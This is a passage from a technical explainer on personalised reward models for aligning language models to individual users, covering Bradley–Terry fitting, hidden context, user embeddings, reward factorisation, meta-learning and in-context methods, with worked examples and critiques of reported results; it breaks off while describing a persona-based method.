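# Personalised reward models and counterfactual reasoning for aligning language models to individual users

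## Why can one reward model misjudge individual users?

A reward model scores a language model's responses, giving higher scores to those people are likely to prefer. Developers usually fit one model to the pooled judgements of many people, then use its scores to train the language model or to pick among its answers. A personalised reward model also takes the user as an input, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another.

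Estimating a personal score requires reasoning about counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different. A record of someone's choices covers only the responses that person saw, but a useful estimate must predict what they would have chosen among other responses. Work on this problem draws on machine learning, the economics of consumer choice and causal inference, the statistical study of the effects of interventions. Researchers test most of this work on simulated users, which are programs that supply feedback in place of people, so the results need careful interpretation.

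### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use a reward model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one a person chose) and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that score well. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT followed, and about 31,000 for the final step. Leading models now go through many more rounds of training, some of them on problems where a program can check the answer, and RLHF mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify.

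People supply choices, not scores, so the fitting needs an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, the chance that a person picks response a over response b is

P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

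loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

This loss is close to zero for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a wide margin, and large for a pair that it ranks wrongly by a wide margin. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, that adding a constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged. A reward of 2.1 therefore means nothing by itself. The formula also has no symbol for the person who made the choice.

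The last step has a brake on it. Developers maximise

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. Without the penalty the policy can drift into odd text that scores well only because the reward model has errors. The best policy under this objective takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. A small β therefore lets the reward dominate.

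Best-of-n selection also uses a reward model, but without further training of the policy. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

### Two cases of pooling

Suppose 70% of users prefer a formal answer to some prompt, 30% prefer an informal one, and each user's choice never varies. The loss is lowest when σ(reward gap) = 0.7, so the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 in favour of the formal answer. This gap describes the population exactly, since a user picked at random chooses the formal answer 70% of the time. But a policy that maximises the reward always gives the formal answer, even to the 30% who prefer the informal one.

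The KL penalty barely reduces the majority's advantage. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved that, with two possible responses, the optimal policy weights each one by the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power 1/β. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. If 70% of people prefer formal answers and the starting model is equally likely to give either kind, then at β = 0.1 the odds of a formal answer are (0.7/0.3)^10, or roughly 4,800 to 1. Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. If half the drafts are formal, the draft chosen from ten is formal about 99.9% of the time.

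Slocum and his co-authors propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that developers can tune the variety of the outputs separately. With the right setting, the policy would write formal answers 70% of the time and informal ones 30%. This mix may fairly represent opinion on a contested question, but answers drawn at random from it would suit the user who receives them only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), which is worse than the 70% from always answering formally. A policy conditioned on the user could reach 100%.

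With three responses, pooling users' preferences can go against the majority too. Suppose 60% of users rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of comparisons against B and 60% against C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. Ranking by this average, as the Borda count voting rule does, puts B first although most users prefer A to B.

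Fitting Bradley–Terry rewards to these users, with every pair equally common, gives B a reward about 0.31 above A's. The fitted model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do. It also predicts that 82% would choose B over C, but all of them do. These errors cancel because, at the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rates against the others must add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The response with the higher total therefore gets the higher reward.

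### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the identity of the person choosing, the criterion that person had in mind or plain inconsistency. Under hidden context, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward function that can take any values, and none of these assumptions quite holds in practice. Without uniform sampling, the ranking depends on which other responses people saw. If the users above had compared only A with B, the fitted gap would have been about 0.41 in favour of A.

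B can be defended as the better choice for a group, since nobody ranks it last, but choices do not show how strongly anyone prefers one response to another. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 units, yet the comparisons go four to one against the information, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. The pooled ranking agrees with average benefit when hidden context acts like the same random noise on every response. They proved that, outside such cases, no method that uses only choices can always recover the ranking by average benefit.

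As in elections, people can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. The 60% in the earlier example could get A ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B.

Their experiment used labels from real people. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and a reward model fitted to the mixture has no way to tell which criterion applied. The researchers tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer:

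- The model fitted to the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of them.
- The model fitted only to harmlessness labels did so for 4%.
- The model fitted only to helpfulness labels did so for 52%.

They also fitted models that output a spread of scores for each response. The spread widened on the mixed data, so developers can detect hidden context without any label for it. A wider spread indicates that people disagree about a response, but it doesn't identify which of them is asking.

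### Users, contexts and noise

Three different populations could produce the same 70/30 split between formal and informal answers. In one, 30% of people always want informal answers. In another, everyone wants formality for work and informality otherwise, and 70% of the prompts are for work. In a third, everyone slightly prefers the formal answer but chooses somewhat carelessly. The pooled data look identical in all three, but only the first requires a reward that differs by user.

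Preferences can differ greatly between contexts. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of conciseness, where the ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. An ordinary reward model can learn this if the prompt makes the task clear. If the user doesn't state the purpose, it is hidden context again, and it may also influence which responses the user sees (confounding, in causal inference). Some disagreement is also noise. Slocum and his co-authors cite a 37% rate of disagreement between raters in the Anthropic dataset and note that researchers attribute much of it to chance. A method that treated all of this disagreement as personal taste would mostly be fitting random variation.

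Telling these apart takes repeated choices by the same people, and the evidence from real users is thin. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where visitors compare anonymous responses from two models. They then compared each person's ranking with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores. They read this as strong evidence that pooled rankings fail most users, but it seems weaker than that because users averaged only 59 queries across 20 models, or about six comparisons per model. Rankings built on so few comparisons would match the pooled one only loosely even if everybody had the same taste. The two methods also gave very different correlations from the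 same votes, which suggests that the choice of method accounts for much of the result.

### One compromise or separate service

Developers who know that users differ can still aim for a single policy. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), for example, estimates a reward for each of several subpopulations and then trains one policy on the whole set. Every user gets the same behaviour, and the question is how much weight each user's losses should get. For personalisation, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, instead write the reward as r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user, and look for the best policy for each u. In practice, these policies share most or all of their parameters, and u may be represented by a short list of numbers or a few past choices.

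*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for serving users separately. It argues that no way of pooling conflicting preferences is neutral about values, and that current practice hides this by treating disagreement as noise. The paper uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting rules, only as an analogy, granting that the theorem's formal conditions do not carry over to RLHF. The worked cases above support the point well enough without the theorem. A compromise is unavoidable when one answer has to serve everybody, as with a published text, but a private chat usually has no such constraint.

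### What knowing the user might be worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas made the largest attempt to quantify this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (November 2026). They used 128,317 English-language votes from Arena, cast in 2024 and 2025 on responses from 105 models. They measured thirteen features of each response, such as length, tables, emoji and links, and had a language model score its accuracy from 0 to 10. They then assumed that each response's utility for each user is built up from its accuracy, its features and the model that wrote it, and that users choose between two responses by the Bradley–Terry rule.

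The weights on these ingredients vary by prompt and by user. Economists call this a random-coefficients model. It estimates each weight's average and spread across the population from how choices shift as the features change, without needing to follow any one person. Accuracy mattered most. Estimated tastes in style differ between users. An average user picks a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, but 42% of users would prefer the response without the table.

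Fradkin and colleagues drew 1,000 simulated users from these estimates and measured how often each would prefer a tailored response to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average utility of the ten models they compared. A router here is a rule for choosing which model's response to serve.

| Rule for choosing the response | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models' responses, knowing the prompt only | 54% |
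| One model per user, chosen from the user's tastes | 55% |
| Best of ten, with tastes learned from 40 simulated choices | 60% |
| Best of ten, knowing the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% |

All of these win rates are the preference model's predictions, and nobody voted on the tailored responses. The same utilities are used to choose and score each response, so the 65% router could not have done worse than the 54% one. Its result is best read as the value of perfect knowledge of a user's tastes, if the estimates are right. Part of the gain comes from having ten drafts to choose from. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote all ten, a router that knew the user would keep about two thirds of its gain in utility, and the method would amount to best-of-n selection with a personal reward.

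A much simpler approach did about as well. The researchers turned the strongest style preferences of 100 simulated users into at most four plain instructions each, such as a request for concise answers, and put them in Gemini's prompt. On the same 100 test prompts, the predicted win rate was 68% with these instructions and 65% with personalised routing. Links account for 42% of the gain from the instructions, and the preference model scores a response higher for including a link whether or not the link works. When links are given no value, the win rates are 61% for the instructions and 64% for routing. Either way, telling a model what the user likes is competitive with more elaborate methods, at least when those preferences are already known.

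The researchers acknowledge that the models in their sample are well behind current ones, and they put more weight on the method than on the exact figures. A harder problem is that their estimates treat each vote as if it came from a new person, so a spread in tastes could mean that people differ or that the same person wants different things from one vote to the next. In every simulation, the researchers assume that people differ. If much of the spread instead comes from individuals varying between votes, a user's past choices would predict the next one less well than the simulations imply, and learning a user's tastes would help less.

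## How can a reward model store a user's preferences as numbers?

A pooled reward model can learn from tens of thousands of prompts, but an ordinary user may judge only a handful of responses, too few to train a separate model of that kind. The methods below therefore share almost all of their parameters between users and store a short list of numbers for each user, which changes how the shared model scores responses. They differ in how they compute this list and how it changes the reward.

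Most of the results are pairwise accuracies, meaning the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is unrealistic with real people because some of their choices are noise.

### An embedding inferred from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, proposed a design that later work often builds on or competes with. Its list of numbers is a user embedding, written z. With a language model, the method works as follows:

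1. A language model turns each prompt and response into a vector (a long list of numbers).
2. A network called the encoder takes the vectors for several pairs that the user has judged, with the user's choices. It outputs a mean and a variance for each entry of z. These describe a normal distribution over embeddings, which should be wide when the choices leave the user's tastes unclear.
3. The program draws one z from this distribution.
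4. A second network, the decoder, takes z and the vector for a new response and outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

The chance that the user picks response a over response b is then σ(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with z as an extra input.

Nobody observes a user's true z, and the exact probability of the user's choices would be an average over every possible z. Variational inference replaces this average with a lower bound that is easier to compute. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over users:

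E[log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z))] − β × KL(q(z | user's pairs) ‖ N(0, I)).

Here q is the encoder's distribution, N(0, I) is a standard normal distribution that is the same for every user, and β is a separate setting from the β in policy training. The first term is high when z helps to predict the user's choices. The second term penalises q for differing from the standard normal. For an entry of z with mean m and variance v, the penalty before multiplying by β is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v). This is zero when m = 0 and v = 1, and 0.82 when m = 1 and v = 0.25. An embedding therefore has to improve the predictions by enough to outweigh its penalty. The penalty also keeps all users' embeddings in one region, so a new user's embedding is likely to be near some that the decoder was trained on.

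All users share the encoder and the decoder, and the system stores only the means and variances for each person. A new user judges a few pairs, and the encoder computes the embedding in one pass without further training. Since the decoder can combine z with a response in complicated ways, the design can represent many forms of taste. But a normal distribution has only one peak, so if someone's first answers fit two very different kinds of user, the distribution must also cover everything in between. The encoder is also unlikely to recognise a taste that nobody in its training data had.

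Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. One type of user always chose the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. With Llama 2 7B as the language model, accuracy was 76%, against 47% for a pooled reward model. With the much smaller GPT-2 it was 75% against 50%, and with four types of user it was 61% against 53%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed. With two types of user, a pooled model can match only one of them on each remaining pair, so the test's design puts its accuracy near 50%. The gain is therefore weak evidence of how much the method would help a population that mostly agrees.

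### Rewards on different scales

A user's choices don't fully determine their rewards. Adding a constant to all of a user's rewards is harmless, but Poddar and colleagues found that the scale of the rewards can also differ widely between users. The model predicts that a user will choose the higher-reward response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5, and practically 100% of the time when it is 50. If a user's choices are consistent, the loss is nearly the same for both gaps, so training can produce rewards that are ten times as spread out for one user as for another.

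When a single policy trains on the rewards of many users, the largest rewards dominate the updates. The scale of a user's rewards also affects how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy, since multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty's coefficient β by ten.

Their remedy replaces the raw reward with the average probability that a response would beat others:

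r′(y, z) = average over other responses y′ of σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z)).

The rescaled reward lies between 0 and 1 for every user. In a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to reach different goals, policies trained on rescaled rewards succeeded more often than policies trained on raw ones. The language experiments measured the accuracy of the reward models.

### Why the embedding can stop working

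An encoder can collapse to giving every user the same distribution, a problem called posterior collapse. The reward then no longer depends on z, and the model is effectively an ordinary pooled reward model. This was already known to happen in other models trained with this kind of objective, and *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) showed that it also happens in variational preference learning.

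They suggest two causes. Human choices are noisy and the texts are long and varied, so early in training z is an unreliable guide to what a user will choose. The decoder also has the whole prompt and response, from which it can predict many choices without knowing the user. Once the decoder makes little use of z, an informative embedding adds nothing to the first term of the objective but still incurs the penalty in the second. Training then pushes every user's distribution to the standard normal, even when β is tiny. Kim and Kim tried β values from 0.0000003 to 0.00003 on simulated users of four types, and the embedding collapsed every time.

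One experiment compared working and collapsed encoders by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a user's preference pairs, which creates an imaginary user with exactly the opposite tastes. A collapsed encoder gave both users the same distribution. With a working encoder, the means changed sign and the variances stayed about the same. Swap-guided preference learning builds this pattern into training in three ways.

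The first is a guidance loss, which the researchers add to the training objective:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap)).

Here μ is the vector of means, ℓ is the vector of log-variances, cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and η sets the balance between the two parts. The loss is zero when the two users' mean vectors point in opposite directions and their log-variance vectors point in the same direction.

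Kim and Kim also replace the single-peaked distribution with one that can have several peaks. They take a draw from a normal distribution and use an inverse autoregressive flow to apply a series of reversible shifts and stretches to it. The encoder supplies the flow with an additional vector, c. Kim and Kim compute c for the real user and for the swapped one, then use half the difference to control the shifts and half the sum to control the stretches. Swapping the choices reverses the sign of the half-difference and leaves the half-sum unchanged, so the flow tends to preserve the mirror pattern.

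In the last change, the decoder uses z to rescale and shift the vector for the response. The researchers tested combinations of the three changes on four types of simulated user, with Llama 3.1 8B. An entry of z counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between users.

| Components | Accuracy | Active entries of z |
|---|---|---|
| None (variational preference learning) | 57.1% | 0% |
| Guidance loss | 57.2% | 0% |
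| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Guidance loss and flow | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flow and rescaling | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

A pooled model scored 57.4%. The guidance loss alone did not prevent collapse, and it added only 0.1 points when combined with the other two parts. Most of the gain came from the flow, although the flow also uses the swapped users, and replacing it with an ordinary flow reduced accuracy to 60.6%. The guidance loss and the rescaling mattered more when the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. In that test, which used a smaller model, removing the rescaling cut accuracy from 61.4% to 58.1%, and removing the guidance loss as well caused the model to collapse again.

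With only two types of user, the full method beat the original by about one point (63.7% against 62.7%), even though the original had not collapsed. The original had 91% of its entries active but barely outperformed a pooled model (62.6%), so an active embedding is not always useful. The gain also shrank with less feedback. When users of the four types supplied only two to four pairs each, the method scored 58.1% and the pooled model 56.9%. Kim and Kim acknowledge that judging separate pairs of responses burdens users, and they hope to extend the method to preferences that people express in ordinary conversation.

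### Base rewards and user weights

Reward factorisation gives the numbers a simpler job. A shared network computes several base rewards for each response, and the user's own reward is their weighted sum:

r(x, y, u) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Kφ_K(x, y).

All users share the base rewards φ, but each user u has their own weights w. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a table of users' ratings by assuming that a few underlying factors explain most of them. A table with a column for every possible text would be too large to store, so here a network computes entries as needed.

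Suppose responses A and B have base rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 3). A user with equal weights of 0.5 gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 1.5, so the chance of choosing A is σ(−0.5), or 38%. The base rewards stay the same for a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), but A's reward is now 1.6 and B's is 0.6, so the chance of choosing A rises to σ(1), or 73%.

Now suppose that the system starts a new user at (0.5, 0.5) and the user picks A. The gap between the base rewards is d = (2, −3), and one step of gradient descent on the usual loss gives

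new w = old w + α × (1 − 0.38) × d,

where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, the weights move to about (0.62, 0.31) and the chance of choosing A rises to 58%. If the user had picked B, which the model thought more likely, the weights would have moved less, to about (0.42, 0.61). A surprising choice moves them further than an expected one.

Repeating the step until the loss stops falling would overfit the weights to this single choice. If the weights must be non-negative and add up to one, the best fit is (1, 0), which ignores the second base reward. If they can take any value, there is no best fit, because larger and larger weights keep improving the prediction. Adding a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights gives (0.28, −0.42), where the negative weight implies, from one choice, that the user dislikes whatever the second base reward measures. Correcting such conclusions takes more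 choices, but far fewer than fitting a whole reward model would.

### Two ways to learn the base rewards

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, uses weights that are non-negative and add up to one. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an existing reward model that represents each response as 4,096 numbers, and train a single linear layer that turns these into base rewards. They fit this layer and the training users' weights at the same time, by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. For a new user they keep the base rewards fixed and fit only the weights. They reported these accuracies on new users:

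| Data | Choices per new user | Pooled model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (1,000 simulated users) | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries (20 real annotators) | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM (643 real participants) | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM suits LoRe unusually well because each simulated user scores responses with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, and the weights are non-negative and add up to one, as in LoRe. In the Reddit data, where people compared two summaries of a post, the gain fell to 2.4 points when the researchers used 150 choices from each training user instead of 100, mainly because the pooled model improved. In PRISM, people from 75 countries rated responses during live conversations with 21 language models. It is the most realistic test and shows the largest gain, but two later teams that ran LoRe on PRISM found that LoRe did slightly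 worse than a pooled model.

The limits on the weights also restrict which tastes LoRe can express. In the example above, the predicted chance that a user chooses A cannot go above 88% or below 5%, the values when all the weight is on one base reward. If every base reward ranks one response above another, LoRe ranks them the same way for every user. It can represent someone who dislikes a quality that the other base rewards favour only if enough people in the training data share that dislike for it to get its own base reward.

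*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction with a method called PReF, which lets weights take any value, including negative ones. The method then has to deal with the fact that the same rewards can come from many different factorisations, a problem that the limits partly hide. Doubling a base reward and halving everybody's weight on it leaves the rewards unchanged, and so does mixing several base rewards together if the weights change to undo the mixing. A penalty on large weights stops the numbers from growing without limit.

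Learning the weights and base rewards together is also unstable, because each multiplies the other and a random start can lead to a poor solution. PReF arranges the training choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table with a few underlying factors, and uses the result as the starting point. A new user doesn't need this step, because the base rewards are already fixed and finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution. PReF also chooses which pairs to show a new user to learn the weights faster.

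The table works only if several people have judged the same pairs, which is rare in public data. PRISM has no such overlap, so the researchers used language models to simulate its participants and add about 50 judgements per prompt. They also built a dataset of 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for long or short answers. GPT-4 examined the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for each base reward in this dataset and described several of the base rewards in terms close to the original traits, such as formal against informal. These labels are only an aid to the reader, since nothing in the method ties a base reward to a quality that people have a name for. A user's stored weights also lose their meaning if developers retrain the base rewards.

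Their main result comes from 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. The first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights on the base rewards from the 84 simulated users. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's original answer and a version tailored to those weights. Volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is encouraging, especially as the base rewards came from simulations. But the study did not also test answers improved with a pooled reward, so part of the gain may come from changes that almost anyone would like.

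PReF also did better than written instructions when language models judged the answers. PRISM's participants had described in their own words how they wanted a model to behave, and answers that followed these descriptions beat untailored ones 62% of the time. PReF's answers beat untailored ones 77% of the time after five choices. Fradkin and colleagues found instructions more competitive, but they wrote theirs from tastes that were already known. People may not describe their own preferences very well.

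Both methods share the base rewards across users and store only the weights for each user. With 40 choices from each person, PReF's accuracy improved little beyond six base rewards, though six numbers can't represent every taste. A user's weights stay the same for every prompt, so someone who wants short summaries but long stories depends on a base reward that already combines the two preferences. Base rewards can do this because they take the prompt as an input, but only for combinations that are common enough in the training data.

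### Weights that allow for uncertainty

LoRe stores a single best estimate of the weights, and PReF uses uncertainty only to choose which questions to ask. Given the same weights, both score responses identically whether a user has made three choices or three hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) combines base rewards with an encoder like the one in variational preference learning. The encoder represents each user as a normal distribution, instead of a point, in a shared space of preferences.

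The method turns each preference pair into a normal distribution over the user's position, then multiplies these distributions together, which gives more influence to the more precise ones. If one pair gives a position of 1 with variance 1 and another gives 3 with variance 4, the combined position is 1.4 with variance 0.8, whereas a simple average of the positions would be 2.

Each base reward also has a distribution in this space, and a user gives more weight to the base rewards that are closer. The squared distance between user u and base reward k is

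W² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖s_u − s_k‖²) / D,

where μ stands for the means, s for the standard deviations and D for the number of dimensions. The weight on k is proportional to e^(−W²/τ), with τ a setting that controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest base reward. With τ = 1, squared distances of 0.20 and 1.59 give the weights (0.8, 0.2) from the earlier example.

Finally, the method makes its predictions less confident when the base rewards disagree. For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the base rewards favour A over B by 2 and −3. The weighted average is 1, and the weighted variance around it is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4² = 4. The predicted chance of choosing A becomes

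σ(1 / √(1 + π × 4/8)) = 65%,

compared with 73% before. During training, this reduces the influence of pairs on which the base rewards disagree. It never changes which of two responses gets the higher score for a given set of weights, because the correction only shrinks the gap between them. Even so, going back to the ordinary loss cut accuracy on PRISM from 61.8% to 58.2%, so the correction seems to help the method learn better base rewards.

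These numbers may not measure uncertainty about the user. The variance of 4 depends only on the weights and the base rewards, so someone who is known to care equally about two qualities gets the same correction as someone whose priorities are unknown. The width of the user's distribution has a similar problem, because multiplying normal distributions always gives a narrower one, even when the pairs point in opposite directions. For example, positions of −3 and 3, each with variance 1, combine to give 0 with variance 0.5. Lee and colleagues want users with varied tastes to have higher uncertainty. The formula ignores whether pairs conflict, so it can do this only if the encoder rates these users' individual pairs as less informative.

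On new users, the method scored 95.1% on PersonalLLM, against 90.5% for a pooled model. The gains with real people were much smaller. The method scored 62.4% against 60.4% on the Reddit summaries, and 61.6% against 60.2% on PRISM, where LoRe scored 59.7%. Its probabilities were also more reliable on PRISM, where the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often people made those choices fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On the larger version of the Reddit data, the gap rose slightly.

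The encoder computes a new user's weights in one pass, which takes 0.6 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues measured 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights step by step. The system can store the weights and reuse them. The weights are positive and add up to one, so, like LoRe's, they can't express a dislike of a base reward. They also don't vary with the prompt. The researchers leave adapting to different contexts and to changes in a user's preferences for future work.

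### Learning a starting point

When a user has made very few choices, the fitted weights depend heavily on their starting values. PReF's penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so before any feedback it scores all responses equally, even those that nearly everyone dislikes. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a starting point from earlier users. This is called meta reward modelling, after meta-learning, in which a program trains on many small tasks (here, one for each user) so that it can learn a new one quickly.

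The method again uses base rewards and weights, with no limits on the weights. It divides each training user's choices into a support set (10% of them) and a query set (the other 90%), and runs two loops:

- **Inner loop.** Each user's weights start at a shared point w₀ and take one gradient step on the support set: w_u = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on u's support set).
- **Outer loop.** The method measures the loss of the updated weights w_u on the query set. It then changes w₀ and the base rewards to reduce this loss across users.

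The outer loop searches for a starting point that works well after the inner step has updated the weights on a small amount of feedback. In the earlier example, one choice moved the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.62, 0.31). Suppose the user's query set contains a pair in which the chosen response scores 1 higher on the first base reward and 1 lower on the second. The starting weights give this choice a 50% chance, and the updated weights give it 58%. The outer loop would adjust w₀ and the base rewards to raise the 58% figure.

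On PRISM, the researchers used an inner step size of only 0.001. One plain gradient step of that size on the example pair would move the weights only to about (0.501, 0.498). Such a small step can reverse a ranking only when two responses are nearly tied or their base rewards are very far apart. The outer loop can help by spreading the base rewards further apart, but much of the method's accuracy may still come from a good shared model.

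An average loss over users can hide the users who are harder to predict. To give them more weight, the outer loop multiplies each user's loss L by σ((L − t)/γ), where t is a threshold near the middle of the current group's losses and γ controls how sharply the multiplier rises with L. If two users have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, with t = 0.65 and γ = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.38 and 0.62.

PRISM and the Reddit summaries dataset both contain choices by real people. On new users, meta reward modelling scored 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6% on Reddit, while a pooled model scored 64.2% and 67.8%. However, meta reward modelling used a newer pretrained reward model to represent the responses than most of the baselines did. With the older one, it scored 64.9% and 69.0%, which reduces its gain over the pooled model to 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit. In the same tests, LoRe scored 63.1% on PRISM, far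 below the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues had reported.

Cai and colleagues also tested the tenth of PRISM users for whom each method did worst. Their method got about 38% of these users' choices right, which was better than the alternatives but worse than guessing. Part of this low accuracy comes from selecting the users with the lowest scores. If the true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would average about 37% by chance. Removing the method's extra emphasis on hard users changed the 38% figure by less than one point.

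All users share w₀ and the base rewards, and the system stores a small set of weights for each person. A new user's weights come from one or a few gradient steps. The system uses only two base rewards, because adding more brought no noticeable improvement. With two, users whose weights are positive and in the same ratio rank every pair of responses identically, so the model can tell people apart mainly along one dimension. Either the differences between these users are simple, or each person made too few choices to reveal anything more complicated.

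The researchers acknowledge three limitations. Their method assumes that a user's preferences stay the same, and existing datasets are poorly suited to testing it on changing preferences because they record each person's preferences at only one time. The two loops add to the computation needed for training, although adapting to a new user still takes little. The researchers measured only how well the reward model predicts choices between existing responses. They did not use it to train a policy or generate text, so they don't know whether the extra accuracy would give users better answers.

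## How can a reward model read a user's preferences from past feedback?

Reward models are usually language models with a scoring layer on top, so they can process a user's past choices as ordinary text. A system can put those choices in the prompt as they are, condense them into a description of the user, or turn them into criteria for judging a particular answer. People can read all three forms, unlike an embedding. Getting the reward model to infer the user's preferences correctly from them is harder than supplying the text.

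### Past choices in the prompt

The simplest method is in-context learning. The system places a few of the user's preference pairs before the new prompt, marking which responses the user chose and rejected, and the reward model uses this context to score a new response. Developers can train the model to use such examples by applying the usual Bradley–Terry loss to many users' choices. They can also skip this training and ask a general-purpose language model which of two responses the user would prefer (LLM-as-a-judge).

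In-context learning needs no separate parameters for each user, and the model can use a new choice as soon as it is added to the prompt. But longer prompts take more computation, and the model may learn patterns from its training examples that don't apply to other users. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on simulated users who preferred to talk about either cats or dogs. With three past choices in the prompt, it predicted every held-out choice correctly. For new simulated users who preferred either birds or rabbits, accuracy fell to 72.5%. The model had partly learned to sort people into cat lovers and dog lovers, which is easier than learning to infer what someone likes.

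Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found an even larger gap between training and testing. As in Poddar and colleagues' work, their simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty. Adding four past choices to the prompt raised accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but the trained model got only 53% right on new prompts, so it had mostly memorised its training data. The labels also had little effect on its predictions, which usually stayed the same when "chosen" and "rejected" were swapped in the examples. Telling the model to rely on the labels raised accuracy by 0.6 points with these two types of user and lowered it by 1.7 points with four types.

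These reward models had at most about a billion parameters. In similar tests by Nam and colleagues, moving to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters raised in-context accuracy only from about 60% to 62%. Even those are much smaller than today's leading models, which may use in-context examples better.

### A persona checked against other choices

A choice doesn't come with a reason. Someone who picks a short answer with a joke in it may have wanted brevity, humour or neither. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, use a language model to propose reasons, then check them against other choices by the same user. They set some of the user's choices aside for validation and proceed as follows:

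1. For each remaining pair, the language model explains which response the user might prefer and predicts the choice. The system discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It does this ten times with random subsets of the pairs, and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the validation choices.
2. The language model turns these explanations into a persona, a short description of the user.
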